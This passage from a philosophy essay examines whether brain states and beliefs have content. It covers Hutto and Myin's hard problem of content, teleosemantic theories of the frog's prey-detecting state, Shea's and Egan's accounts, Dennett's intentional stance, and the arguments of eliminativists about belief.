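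He is probably right that a feeling of meaning doesn't prove that a thought has truth conditions. But if content depends on relations to the world, we shouldn't expect to find it by examining a feeling, so failing to find it there is no evidence that thoughts lack it.

### The hard problem of content

Hutto and Myin have a more direct argument. The number of rings in a tree trunk varies with the tree's age, so the rings carry information about its age. But the rings are not true or false. If a brain state carries information about cats only in this sense, then it isn't true or false either.

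In *Radicalizing enactivism*, Hutto and Myin use "the hard problem of content" to name the task of explaining how content could arise from natural facts. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists truth, reference, accuracy and logical properties as the features that need explaining. Hutto and Myin think that existing theories don't explain them, and that the basic forms of thinking we share with animals therefore involve no content.

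Cognitive scientists often describe brains as extracting, storing and combining information. Hutto argues that if information is only covariation, this can't literally mean that brains extract, store and combine contents. A brain can store and combine physical states that covary with things outside it, but this doesn't give those states truth conditions.

The philosopher Marcin Miłkowski replies that other philosophers solved the hard problem decades ago. Hutto and Myin's argument succeeds against anyone who thinks content is nothing more than covariation, but few of their opponents think this. The best-known theories that go beyond covariation add biological function.

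### Frogs, flies and pellets

A pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin, even if disease stops it from secreting any. On the usual account, an organ's function is whatever its predecessors did that led natural selection to favour them. An organ can therefore fail to perform its function, and teleosemantics uses this possibility to explain how a brain state can be wrong. On this view, a state's content depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it, and the state may be false if those systems malfunction or if conditions differ from those in which they evolved.

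The standard example is a frog that darts out its tongue at passing flies, but also at small pellets. Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, recorded from single fibres in the frog's optic nerve. They found that the fibres responded to patterns of local variation in light rather than to its brightness. Philosophers have since argued about what the brain state that triggers the frog's tongue represents. There are three popular answers, which disagree about when the frog is wrong. In this table, the insect and the pellet are both small, dark and moving:

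| What the state represents | Frog snaps at a fly | Frog snaps at another edible insect | Frog snaps at a pellet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | Correct | Mistaken | Mistaken |
| Frog food | Correct | Correct | Mistaken |
| Something small, dark and moving | Correct | Correct | Correct |

Fodor argued that natural selection can't settle which of these answers is right. If the small, dark, moving things around ancestral frogs were nearly always flies, snapping at such things was just as useful as snapping at flies. The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so only the pumping is a function of the heart.

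This reply is correct, but it doesn't settle the frog's case. Ancestral frogs did well both because they responded to small, dark, moving things and because those things fed them, so a theory needs some further rule to choose between these two causes.

Ruth Millikan looks at the system that uses the state, here the one that catches prey. That system helped frogs survive only when there was food where they snapped, so on her view the state represents frog food. Karen Neander looks instead at the system that produces the state. A frog's eyes can't detect whether something is nutritious, so selection can't have favoured them for responding to nutrition. On her view the state represents something small, dark and moving, so a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet has seen it correctly, while a frog with certain kinds of brain damage is mistaken when it tries to catch the experimenter's hand.

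Paul Pietroski tests Millikan's view with a story about colour-blind creatures called kimu. A mutation gives some of them an inner state that red things cause. They enjoy this state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state represents that there are fewer snorf in that direction. Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one. If someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, a kimu with the mutation would walk up to it.

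Neander's theory gives the more natural answer, that the state represents red. But Millikan has a good reason for separating what a state represents from what triggers it. We want to say that a tortoise can think there is food ahead, even though it can't see that something is nutritious.

Neander's theory seems more useful for explaining what sets off the frog's tongue, and Millikan's for explaining why snapping usually gets the frog a meal. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* counts this kind of indeterminacy as a problem for a theory only where science and common sense support a single content, which they may not do for frogs.

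All three answers imply that the frog is right when it snaps at a fly and wrong when it snaps at a large hand, so the dispute doesn't show that the frog's state has no content. As with Quine's rabbit, the disagreement is over how exact the content is.

Hutto has a different objection. He accepts that evolution can settle what the frog's state is aimed at, but denies that it can settle how the frog represents it. Lois Lane thinks of one man as Superman and as Clark Kent, and Hutto thinks a state with content must likewise represent its object in some particular way. Natural selection can't supply this, since a frog that catches a fly gets the same meal however it thinks of the fly.

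This sets a higher standard than the hard problem requires. Most teleosemantic theories are meant to explain what a state refers to, and leave ways of thinking to some other theory. On a Russellian view, ways of thinking are not part of content, so a state could be true or false even if nothing settled how the animal thought of its object. Hutto would need a separate argument that being aimed at something never gives a state a truth condition, because his remarks about ways of thinking don't show this.

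### What a representation does

Teleosemantics may also attribute content too widely. Some bacteria contain tiny magnets that align them with the earth's magnetic field and so steer them down into mud with little oxygen. Oxygen is bad for them, and an experimenter with a bar magnet can kill them by leading them up into oxygen-rich water. Fred Dretske once considered this a possible case of misrepresentation in nature. But we can explain everything the bacteria do without mentioning content, because the field turns the magnets and the bacteria turn with them.

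William Ramsey argued in 2007 that a theory of representation must explain both what determines a state's content and how the state serves as a representation for the system it belongs to. He called the second requirement the job description challenge. The firing pin in a rifle is his example of something that fails it. When someone pulls the trigger, the pin moves and the bullet leaves the barrel. The pin's movement correlates with the finger's, as the designer intended, but saying that the pin represents that someone has pulled the trigger adds nothing to the mechanical explanation.

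Ramsey thinks that many of the states cognitive scientists call representations don't represent anything, any more than a gun's firing pin does. Martínez (2025) confirms in *Mental Representation* that scientists still often explain how people, animals and machines perform tasks by positing inner states that stand for other things. A reply to Ramsey would have to show that these explanations would be worse without the content, not just that scientists find the term useful.

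### Shea's reply

Shea offers probably the strongest recent answer. He starts from what content is supposed to explain, which is how an animal manages to deal successfully with its surroundings. His account has three main parts:

- **Task functions.** The system reliably brings about some outcome, such as getting a rat to food from many different starting points. Natural selection, learning from feedback or the outcome's contribution to the animal's survival has made this behaviour persist.
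- **Useful relations.** The system has inner states that correlate with things outside it, or that are related to one another as those things are related, as marks on a map are.
- **Processing.** The system performs its task by carrying out a series of operations on these states, and the operations work because of those relations.

A state's content is then the condition that explains, through these relations, how the system succeeds. If a rat is at the south end of the maze but its cells fire as they normally do at the north end, the state is incorrect, which explains why the rat goes the wrong way.

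Shea admits that we could always, in principle, explain the rat's behavior without mentioning content, by describing how its surroundings affect its senses, how its neurons affect one another, and how its movements affect its surroundings. Attributing content is justified only if it gives us a better explanation. Shea denies that the bacterium represents anything, because a description in terms of content would only repeat each step of the physical explanation. For the rat, he thinks, the physical explanation leaves out a pattern. The rat can reach the food by many routes, and what its successes have in common is that its inner states match where it and the food are. Appealing to true beliefs has the same advantage when we explain Sydney's success in getting a beer.

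If content depends on history, an exact duplicate of a person might lack it. In one thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a living person. According to earlier versions of teleosemantics, Swampman has no representations because he has no evolutionary past. Shea agrees that he has none at first, but thinks he also has no successes yet for representations to explain. On Shea's view, Swampman begins to acquire representations as soon as he starts learning and keeping himself alive. This is still odd, but less odd than claiming that he could live for years without representing anything.

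Rosenberg accepts Shea's description of how neuroscientists use the word "representation" and thinks it supports eliminativism. He points out that Shea deliberately sets aside representations whose content depends on consciousness, on justifying a person's beliefs, on giving reasons to other people, or on having a sentence-like structure. Beliefs are the states that typically have these features, so Rosenberg says eliminativists will treat Shea's account as a tacit admission by neuroscientists that their theories of representation provide no foundation for folk psychology.

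Shea says that his theory doesn't cover beliefs, and he opens the book with a remark by the philosopher Martin Davies that correlation and function are unlikely to explain what beliefs are about. But he is leaving beliefs for later, not denying that they have content. Rosenberg can't insist that content requires those four features, because he relies on the philosopher Paul Boghossian's suggestion that to have content is simply to have a truth condition. Shea's states have conditions under which they are correct. If his explanations of the rat are as good as he thinks, something in the nervous system has content, even if it is still unclear how a belief about pandas gets its content.

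### Beliefs that are neither true nor false

Hutto holds that many beliefs have no content. He defines the most basic kind of belief as an attitude that is directed at a situation but does not represent it in a way that could be true or false. He calls this a pure intentional attitude, where "intentional" means "directed at something". Propositional attitudes are also directed at situations, but they have content, and Hutto thinks only people who have learned a language can have them.

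Hutto therefore rejects what he calls the Content Requirement, the rule that nothing is a belief unless it has content. The rule seems obvious because we can always ask what a believer believes. He replies that in answering, we may only be identifying the situation the belief is directed at.

Hutto's main example comes from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat, which leaps into a tree. The cat slips away without the dog noticing, and the dog goes on barking at the tree. We naturally say that the dog believes the cat is up there. If it had chased a squirrel instead, it might have believed there was a squirrel in the tree, or mistaken the squirrel for a cat, or believed only that there was something up there to chase. As with Fido and his bone, Hutto sees no principled way to decide which.

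Hutto considers three ways of keeping the Content Requirement. Carruthers credits animals with thoughts built out of concepts, but Hutto thinks nobody can explain how those concepts get their content. Davidson denies that animals have beliefs, which conflicts with how people normally talk about them. Tamar Gendler puts automatic, habitual reactions into a separate category she calls alief. She says a frog chasing a pellet has an alief with roughly the content that something small, round and black is ahead, that it is appealing as food, and that the tongue should move towards it. Hutto objects that Gendler still has to explain where this content comes from.

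So he accepts that the dog has a belief but denies that the belief has content. The argument depends heavily on his claim that teleosemantics has failed to explain content. If Shea or Millikan can explain how a dog's inner states have truth conditions, we need not deny either that the dog has beliefs or that its beliefs have content.

### Can such a belief be mistaken?

The dog under the empty tree seems to have made a mistake. Hutto can't say it has a false belief, but he can say its behaviour is unsuccessful. He quotes Hilary Putnam's remark that evolution designed dogs' ideas to be "successful or unsuccessful" rather than true or false.

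However, an action can fail even when the belief behind it is true. Suppose the cat had stayed in the tree until the dog gave up and went home. The dog would still have failed to catch it, but it wouldn't have been wrong about where the cat was. We need some way to distinguish a dog that is wrong about where the cat is from one that is right but fails to catch it.

Hutto could say that the first dog's attitude is directed at a situation that doesn't exist, the cat's being in the tree, while the second dog's is directed at one that does. He does say that beliefs can be directed at merely possible situations. But then each attitude has a condition that the world either meets or doesn't, which is very hard to distinguish from a truth condition. On Stalnaker's theory, a content just is a set of ways the world could be, so Hutto's basic beliefs would already have contents.

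If he says instead that the dog's attitude can be directed only at things that exist, he avoids this problem but can no longer explain what the dog is doing at the empty tree. He might reply that a real truth condition requires the dog to think of the cat in some particular way, but that brings back the demand that teleosemantics had good reason to reject. The basic beliefs he describes therefore seem to have rough content. The lack of a sentence that captures it exactly shows at most that the content cannot be put into words.

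### Inference and conflict

Hutto thinks contentless beliefs have no logical relations to other beliefs, and that argument therefore can't change them directly. This fits some human reactions well. Someone may be completely convinced that spiders in her country are harmless and still jump when she sees one. It fits animals less well, because a dog that thinks a cat is up a tree will leave the tree if it sees the cat running across the lawn, which looks like changing its mind in response to evidence.

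Contentless states could still cause one another in regular ways, as they did in the creature with the uninterpreted formulas. The sight of the cat on the lawn might cause the dog to lose one state and acquire another. But without content, we couldn't say that the dog had drawn the right conclusion, only that one state had followed another. Hutto would also need to explain, without appealing to shared content, why the dog's belief about the tree combines with its desire to catch the cat and not with its desire for dinner.

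Hutto's view does better with people who seem to disagree with themselves. He describes McX, who sincerely says that members of all races deserve the same respect, but whose startle responses to African and Caucasian faces differ. Some philosophers hold that such a person really believes what he says, others that he really believes what his reactions suggest, and others that he believes both or goes back and forth. Schwitzgebel thinks the person is somewhere in between, so we shouldn't simply say that he has the belief or lacks it. Hutto explains the case by saying that McX has one belief with content and another without, so he doesn't have to believe a contradiction.

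But two beliefs normally conflict because they can't both be true, and on this account McX's reaction can't be true or false. The conflict has to be practical: one state leads him to treat people equally, and the other interferes. That may fully describe a startle response, but it is less convincing for someone who says that women make good surgeons yet finds some reason to prefer a man whenever she has to choose a surgeon. Her choices seem to depend on an assumption about women that could be false, whether or not she ever puts it into words.

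### How language could add content

Even if Hutto is right that animals have no contentful beliefs, he has to explain how people come to have them. On a common view, words get their meaning from thoughts, so "cat" refers to cats because people use it to express thoughts about cats. Hutto can't accept this for the first speakers, because on his view they had no contentful thoughts to express. He needs public language to have content of its own. Shea considers that view defensible but doesn't adopt it.

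Research on signalling may help explain how content could arise. The philosopher David Lewis used game theory to explain how a group could settle on conventional signals. Brian Skyrms later showed, with proofs and computer simulations, that natural selection or simple learning could produce such signals even among creatures as simple as microorganisms. A sender reacts to some condition, a receiver reacts to the signal, and both do better when their reactions fit together, even if neither can think.

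Rosenberg draws a more radical lesson from the same research. He thinks that if signals can coordinate behaviour without contentful thought behind them, so can human words, and that the meaning of words is as much an illusion as the content of beliefs. He accepts Boghossian's point that the best arguments against content in the mind apply equally well to content in language. Critics say this makes eliminativism self-refuting, but it is at least consistent in treating brains and words alike.

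Hutto has to treat a speaker's words and a rat's brain states differently. He could point out that speakers correct one another. If a child calls a fox a dog, her parents tell her she is wrong, and in time she learns to correct herself. A community can thus set a standard that an individual's use of a word may fail to meet. But learning and natural selection also set standards that a rat's brain states may fail to meet. If those standards are not enough to make the rat's states true or false, Hutto needs to explain why the parents' corrections are enough to make the child's words true or false.

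## Content as a measure supplied by the observer

Shea looks for the facts that give a brain state its content, while Hutto and Rosenberg deny that such facts exist for most or all brain states. Other philosophers think the search rests on a mistake about what we do when we mention content. They accept that real inner states cause our behaviour, but they think we use propositions to keep track of these states much as we use numbers to keep track of temperatures. The air in a room at 20 °C has a real temperature, but it does not contain the number 20.

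### Numbers and propositions

Around 1980, Paul Churchland pointed out a parallel between how we describe physical quantities and how we describe mental states. We say that an object "has a mass of *n*", where *n* is a number, and that a person "believes that *p*" or "fears that *p*", where *p* is a proposition. In both cases, laws use relations among these numbers or propositions. An object of mass *m* under a net force *f* accelerates at *f*/*m*, and someone who fears that *p* wants not-*p* to be true. Churchland used the parallel to argue that folk psychology is a theory, and so might be false.

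Robert Matthews uses the comparison with measurement to question what belief is. "Sydney believes that there is beer in the refrigerator" looks grammatically like "Sydney owns a dog", so philosophers usually take believing to be a relation, in this case to a proposition. *The measure of mind* (Matthews 1994) discusses how the comparison threatens this assumption. "The room has a temperature of 20 °C" also seems to relate a room to a number, but nobody thinks that being warm consists in standing in a relation to a number. In his later book of the same title, Matthews also rejects the view that each attitude requires an explicit inner representation with a particular causal role.

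Some features of a scale correspond to nothing in the objects we measure. Suppose a function *h* gives each room a number, with *h*(*a*) greater than *h*(*b*) exactly when room *a* is hotter than room *b*. If the numbers must also preserve comparisons between differences in temperature, we can replace *h* only with α*h* + β, where α is positive. For example, we convert Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, so 20 °C and 68 °F label the same state.

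| Scale | Room A | Room B | Room C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celsius | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Fahrenheit | 50 | 68 | 104 |

On both scales C is the hottest room, and the gap between B and C is twice the gap between A and B. But C's number is twice B's only in Celsius, so "twice as hot" and the Celsius zero are features of the scale, not of the rooms.

Some relations among propositions clearly correspond to causal relations among the states they label. The proposition that there is beer in the refrigerator contradicts the proposition that there is none, and someone who comes to believe the second usually stops believing the first. Other relations seem to hold only among the propositions. A proposition has infinitely many logical consequences, but nobody has infinitely many inner states to match them. A child can believe that 2 + 2 = 4 without believing a difficult mathematical theorem. But if a proposition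 is a set of ways the world could be, as Stalnaker holds, "2 + 2 = 4" and the theorem express the same proposition, because both are true however the world might be.

The grammar of a "that"-clause may also belong only to the way we label a belief. Egan thinks that when we say someone believes that it is raining, we attribute a complex of causes to that person and use the clause to specify which one. We don't imply that anything in the person has the structure of a sentence (Egan 2025, quoted in Orlandi 2026, *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*).

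Truth is the hardest case for the analogy with measurement. If our labels only have to preserve the causal relations inside a creature, such as the one with the uninterpreted formulas, its truth conditions are a matter of convention, like the zero of the Celsius scale. But if the labels also have to preserve its relations to things outside it, some readings of the formulas are better than others. Most of the dispute depends on which relations the labels have to preserve, and the analogy doesn't settle that.

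Orlandi objects that the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit is more arbitrary than the choice of which belief to attribute to someone, and that it is unclear what different scales for belief would be. Davidson's answer was to compare Quine's rival translations to different temperature scales. The comparison works for "rabbit" and "undetached part of a rabbit", since both make the speaker right on the same occasions. It fails for the rival contents of the frog's brain state, because a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake if the content is "fly" but not if it is "something small, dark and moving", whereas switching between Celsius and Fahrenheit never changes which room counts as hotter. The frog's case is more like measuring a parcel's weight and its width, which are different facts about the parcel.

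### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett holds the best-known version of interpretationism, the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, sets out the view using Dennett's example of a chess computer. There are three ways to predict its next move:

- **The physical stance.** We trace the effects of each input through the circuits. This would work in principle but is hopeless in practice.
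- **The design stance.** We use our knowledge of the program and assume that it runs as its designers intended.
- **The intentional stance.** We work out what a sensible move would be, given the computer's information, and expect it to make that move.

An intentional system is anything whose behaviour we can usefully predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. We assign it the beliefs it ought to have, given its senses and history, and the desires it ought to have, given its needs. Then we expect it to act rationally on them.

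We can attribute beliefs to a system without describing how it works inside. Dennett imagines two robots, Ruth and Sally, that both act like a woman called Mary. Ruth's inner processes closely match Mary's, while Sally's program uses quite different methods to get the same results. We can use Mary's beliefs and desires to predict both robots' actions equally well, so Dennett thinks we can attribute those beliefs and desires to both. He compares a belief to a centre of gravity. We can say true and useful things about where a chair's centre of gravity is, even though it isn't one of the chair's parts.

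He also argues that people who share a belief need not share an inner state. In his example, Jacques shoots a Frenchman in Trafalgar Square, Sherlock arrests him on the spot, Tom reads about it in the *Times* and Boris in *Pravda*. All four believe that a Frenchman has committed a murder in Trafalgar Square, but their histories and interests differ so much that they are unlikely to share any one functional state. Stich agrees, but on his account of belief reports their inner states only have to be similar enough.

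In *True Believers*, Dennett says realists think having a belief is like having a virus, an objective matter inside the body, while interpretationists think it is more like having style or talent. Dennett wants to keep some of the realists' objectivity. He imagines a Martian who can predict everything people do from physics alone, without treating anyone as a believer. An Earthling overhears a woman on the phone to her husband, who is bringing his boss home to dinner and will buy some wine on the way. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian reaches the same result by an immense calculation and can't understand how the Earthling did it so easily.

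Dennett concludes that the Martian has missed a real pattern. If the husband met a closed road or a broken traffic light, he would take a different route and still arrive with the wine. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes Dennett's remark that such patterns "impose themselves, not quite inexorably but with great vigor". They exist whether or not anyone notices them, but only someone who thinks in terms of beliefs and desires will notice them.

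The definition also seems to include thermostats. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests attributing beliefs only when doing so brings together episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. The many routes the husband might take home meet this condition. A thermostat's responses probably don't, since a physical description already shows what they have in common.

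### Do believers have to be rational?

Stich's main objection is that the intentional stance assumes ideal rationality, and people often reason badly. An ideally rational system believes everything that follows from its beliefs. Suppose an astronaut sees an asteroid through the window but forgets to allow for its gravity when he sets the controls, and his craft goes into a spin. His forgetting is a good explanation of the spin, but it makes no sense if he must believe everything that follows from his beliefs. Stich adds that if people were ideally rational, psychologists who study mistakes in reasoning would be studying something impossible.

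Dennett's first answer is that beliefs and desires stop giving a coherent description when someone is irrational, so we have to switch to the design stance. Stich replies with the example of a boy at a lemonade stand who gives him two cents too little change. Stich supposes that the boy is still bad at sums, not that he is cheating or thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents, and goes on treating him as someone with beliefs. Dennett answers in *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981) that no account of the boy's beliefs and desires will make complete sense of his mistake, so at some point we have to describe it at another level.

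Dennett also suggests that evolution makes creatures largely rational, because natural selection favours true beliefs. Stich points out that selection favours useful beliefs, even if they are false. An animal that falls ill after one meal may do well to avoid every food that looks similar, even if most of those foods are harmless.

A more promising answer is to allow for imperfect intentional systems, with specified weaknesses in memory or reasoning. Dennett once compared this to adding a rule to chess that allows a certain number of illegal moves. He later accepted that we correct our predictions using what we know about people's actual habits, but insisted that these corrections add to a basic framework of rationality. Stich doubts that the framework exists. He asks whether Descartes ought to have believed his theory of vortices, or whether a frog ought to believe that there is a fly ahead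 or only that there is food, and thinks we hardly know what such questions mean. On Stich's own account, we compare other people with ourselves, which explains why familiar mistakes don't trouble us and bizarre ones do.

Stich is right that we readily explain familiar mistakes by people's beliefs, but the measurement analogy is compatible with this. Logical consequence is a relation between propositions, which are the scale in this analogy. Someone who concludes that a believer must accept every consequence of a belief is attributing a feature of the scale to the person. Dennett can keep the intentional stance if he gives up the assumption that believers are ideally rational.

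Stich's other objection is harder to answer. Dennett admits that we would be shaken to discover that some "people" were puppets controlled by Martians via radio. Yet we could still predict the puppets' behaviour from the intentional stance, so by his definition they would have beliefs. Stich concludes that our ordinary notion of belief, at least where we hold people responsible for what they do, also depends on how their behaviour is produced.

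### Egan's explanatory gloss

Egan applies the idea of an observer's measure to structures inside the brain. *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* (Egan, 2026) summarises her view in three claims: no special relation has to hold between a mental state and what it represents, the same kind of state could have had a different content or none, and people always attribute content for some practical purpose.

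Egan (2013), in *How to think about mental content*, uses a model by Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise of how someone reaches for an object. It has three steps:

1. The brain works out where the hand is, using signals from the muscles and information about the angles of the joints.
2. It subtracts the hand's position from the target's.
3. It converts the difference into changes in the angles of the joints.

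Suppose a woman's hand is at (5, 10) and a cup is at (30, 25) on a grid centred on the point where she is looking. The second step gives (30, 25) − (5, 10) = (25, 15), which is how far her hand has to move in each direction. Her brain repeats the calculation as her hand moves, until the difference is zero.

A sailor who knows how to get from his home port to his ship, and from the port to some buried treasure, can use the same subtraction to find his course from the ship to the treasure. The mathematics is therefore not specifically about hands or cups. Egan calls the vectors the mechanism's *mathematical content*, and the positions of the hand and the cup its *cognitive content*. She thinks that, of the two, only mathematical content belongs to the theory proper. The theory also describes the physical structures that carry out the calculation, and the facts about the surroundings that explain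 why it usually gets the hand to the cup. When scientists say that a structure represents the cup's position, they add what she calls a gloss, which connects the theory to their original question of how people manage to grasp things.

The gloss also lets us speak of mistakes. If the woman puts on glasses that shift everything she sees to one side, her brain may subtract as accurately as before, but her hand will miss the cup. We can then say her brain has misrepresented where the cup is. For Egan, this judgement depends on the task we were trying to explain, since the mathematics is still correct.

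Egan supports her view with an imaginary visual mechanism whose states vary with the edges of objects on Earth. On another planet, where light behaves differently, the states of an identical mechanism vary with shadows. A textbook for both planets could describe the mechanism as representing "edgedows", a category that includes edges and shadows. Egan thinks this textbook would be just as correct as the original Earth textbook, but readers would find it much harder to use, so the content has to suit the audience as well as the mechanism.

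The content an observer assigns also has to fit the facts. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, says we could interpret a system's states as representing share prices only if they tracked share prices. But she thinks several interpretations will usually fit, and theorists choose among them according to their interests. Someone studying a frog's place in its habitat may say its internal state represents a fly, while someone studying its visual system may say the same state represents something small, dark and moving. Egan denies that she is an interpretationist in the usual sense, because the structures inside the frog have their causal roles however anyone interprets them.

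### Objections to the gloss

Orlandi replies that inexact content is still content, and that it need not depend on our interests. It also does not matter that the same kind of state might have meant something else in another system. A barometer can serve as an altimeter in one setting and a tyre gauge in another, but we can still say what it measures in each.

Neander, in *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist*, argues that theorists' different interests don't give the animal different contents. An ecologist can explain that toads eat certain prey without supposing that a toad thinks of anything as prey, because only the ecologist needs that concept. Neander thinks visible features are the right content for explaining how the toad recognises things. A scientist who also wants to explain how the toad turns towards its target will add a location to this content, but won't replace it. If two equally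 good methods supported different contents, we might conclude that the state really has both.

Neander also asks where the theorist's interests come from. The aim of explaining vision is itself about vision, so anyone who explains content by people's aims has already assumed some content. In her reply, posted below Neander's paper, Egan says she is describing how cognitive scientists attribute content, not giving a theory of what content is. This avoids the circularity, but, as Neander points out, it also means Egan's account no longer competes with theories of what content is.

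The circularity is a problem for anyone who wants a general theory. *How Beliefs Are Like Colors* (Curry 2018) defends the view that to believe something is to live in a pattern that an actual observer identifies with taking the world to be a certain way. Identifying such a pattern looks very much like having a belief about someone, so the observer seems to need an observer too. The problem is less serious for Dennett, who requires only that the intentional stance *would* work, whether or not anyone adopts it.

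Critics have also attacked the parts of Egan's theory that are supposed to be independent of the observer. Facchin, in *Troubles with mathematical contents*, argues that mathematical content fails widely accepted tests for a theory of content, including the requirement that content be determinate. For example, if a device's states stand for 2, 3 and 5, we can say it adds 2 and 3 to get 5. But if we double every number, the same states stand for 4, 6 and 10, and the device still adds correctly. This needn't worry Egan if she treats the numbers as a scale, but then mathematical content is no more part of the device than cognitive content is.

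Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, argue that neuroscientists can't identify the relevant structures without using content. They look for activity that correlates with something in the experiment, such as the start of a visual cue, suppose that the activity represents it, and then revise their ideas about both the activity and what it represents. They may decide that the timing of the signals matters rather than their rate, or that a population of cells is involved rather than a single cell. Egan, in *Author’s Reply to Mace and Roskies*, answers that the cue helps determine the content but is not itself the content, and that a provisional attribution of content can help scientists discover a structure without being part of the finished theory. This is a good answer, and it fits what we saw with the syntactic theory of mind, where psychologists might begin with content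 and later do without it.

In *Decoding cognitive neuroscience*, Heemskerk accepts Egan's requirement that content can explain something only if it is essential to the theory and has a naturalistic basis. He argues that content meets both conditions in at least some neuroscientific studies.

### True reports or useful ones?

"The room is at 20 °C" is literally true, although the number belongs to our scale. "Sydney believes that there is beer in the refrigerator" can also be literally true, if she is in the state that the "that"-clause picks out. On the measurement view, then, belief reports can be true and not just useful. Dennett can also count them as true whenever the pattern in someone's behaviour is really there.

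It is less clear whether *beliefs* can be true on this view. The number 20 is even, but its evenness explains nothing about the room. If truth were like evenness, the truth of Sydney's belief would explain nothing about her, yet it seems to explain why she gets her beer. Egan would say that we can explain her success by describing how her inner states normally correlate with her surroundings and how they move her arm. But Shea uses the same kinds of facts to say when a state is correct. If Sydney's success depends on a match between her state and what is in the refrigerator, then the truth of her belief corresponds to something real, unlike the evenness of 20.

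### Eliminativism in a milder tone?

Dennett sometimes sounds like an eliminativist. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote his 1987 description of an emerging consensus that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs, though in practice we can't do without talking about them. Egan says that inner states can be accurate or inaccurate only relative to a gloss, and that content causally explains nothing. *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* concludes, in line with Hutto and Myin's view, that if arguments like Egan's succeed, they give reason to think some forms of cognition have no content.

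Egan thinks we will need to attribute content as long as we see ourselves as creatures who solve problems and make mistakes, so she denies that she is an eliminativist. But eliminativists about content can agree that attributing it is useful. If a state has no truth condition until an observer supplies one, Egan and the eliminativists disagree mainly about how scientists should talk.

The measurement analogy suggests a less drastic conclusion, since a room has a temperature even though we can measure it on different scales. If a good label has to preserve a state's relations to the surroundings and its part in the animal's success, then the state's content is at least partly a fact about the animal, and the observer only makes it more exact. When Sydney opens an empty refrigerator, every reasonable interpretation of her belief implies that she was wrong. The observer's interests matter only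 in cases like the frog and the pellet, where reasonable interpretations conflict.

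## Whether denying content means denying belief

Suppose that Rosenberg is right, and nothing in Sydney's head is true or false. It may seem to follow at once that she has no beliefs, but the full argument has several steps:

1. "Belief" is a term in a folk theory of the mind.
2. According to that theory, beliefs have content.
3. Nothing has content, or at least nothing that explains behaviour does.
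4. So nothing matches the theory's description of a belief.
5. So there are no beliefs.

Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, distinguish four claims that eliminativists about belief tend to make:

- "Belief", "desire" and similar words are theoretical terms of a commonsense theory, folk psychology.
- Folk psychology is seriously mistaken about what produces behaviour.
- A mature science of the mind will not mention beliefs and desires.
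- Beliefs and desires do not exist.

They find the links between these claims murky. Some writers seem to argue directly from the theory's mistakes to the conclusion that beliefs don't exist, from which it follows that science won't refer to them. Others seem to argue from the theory's mistakes that science won't refer to beliefs, and from there that beliefs don't exist, but they seldom defend that last step. It needs a defence, because armchairs exist even though no mature science refers to them.

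It also matters which version of step 3 an eliminativist accepts. Rosenberg denies that anything has content. Someone impressed by Stich's argument about duplicates might say only that contentful states don't explain what people do. Folk psychology says that beliefs both have content and explain behaviour, so nothing would then fit its whole description. But there would still be states with content and states that explain behaviour, and at least one of these kinds may well deserve to be called belief.

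### Is folk psychology a theory?

Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, begins with the ease with which people explain and predict one another's behaviour. He thinks that explanations need at least rough laws. For example, someone who hopes that *p* and then discovers that *p* will be pleased that *p*. Few people could list such laws, but everyone relies on them, and words like "hope" and "belief" get their meaning from their place in this network of laws. Churchland also uses this account to explain how we know that other people have minds. On his view, the claim that another person has beliefs is a hypothesis that explains what she does. A Martian with a quite different psychology could arrive at the same hypothesis, so we needn't generalise from our own case.

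Most people will object that they don't need a hypothesis to know what they believe. Sellars had already answered this with a story, which Stich and Ravenscroft retell. Our ancestors once talked only about public objects and behaviour. A genius called Jones wondered why people act intelligently even when they are silent, and suggested that they were talking inwardly. He taught his friends to explain one another's behaviour this way, and with practice they could report their own inner speech without first observing their behaviour, just as we report our thoughts. But Jones's theory could still be wrong, and then their reports would be wrong too.

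In *What Could Antirealism About Ordinary Psychology Possibly Be* (2002), the philosopher Crispin Wright describes a similar answer to people who find it self-evident that they have beliefs. An opponent can say that this feeling shows only how thoroughly we have learned to report having them. Both points show that reporting beliefs fluently doesn't prove that they exist, though neither is evidence against them.

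Stich and Ravenscroft are more worried that "folk psychology" is ambiguous. It can mean whatever in people's heads enables them to predict and explain behaviour. That might be a set of statements about beliefs and desires, or it might be more like a manual for tying shoelaces. An instruction such as "Cross the left lace over the right" can be good or bad advice, but it can't be true or false. If the mechanism consists only of instructions, then folk psychology in this sense can't be false, and the eliminativist's argument lacks a premise it needs. The same is true if people predict others by simulation, which means feeding imagined beliefs and desires into their own decision-making and seeing what they would decide.

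"Folk psychology" can also mean the platitudes about the mind that nearly everyone accepts, or a theory that organises them. Both contain claims, whatever mechanism people use to understand one another. Stich once wrote that simulation theory would defeat eliminativism, but Ravenscroft and others persuaded him that eliminativists could argue against the platitudes instead.

The argument about content needs only one platitude, that beliefs can be true or false. William Ramsey, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on eliminative materialism, argues that eliminativists don't need folk psychology to be a theory. He says they need only claim that something must meet certain requirements to fit our concept of belief, and that nothing comes close to meeting them. Cherubs, for example, aren't part of any quasi-scientific theory, but that doesn't give us a reason to think they exist.

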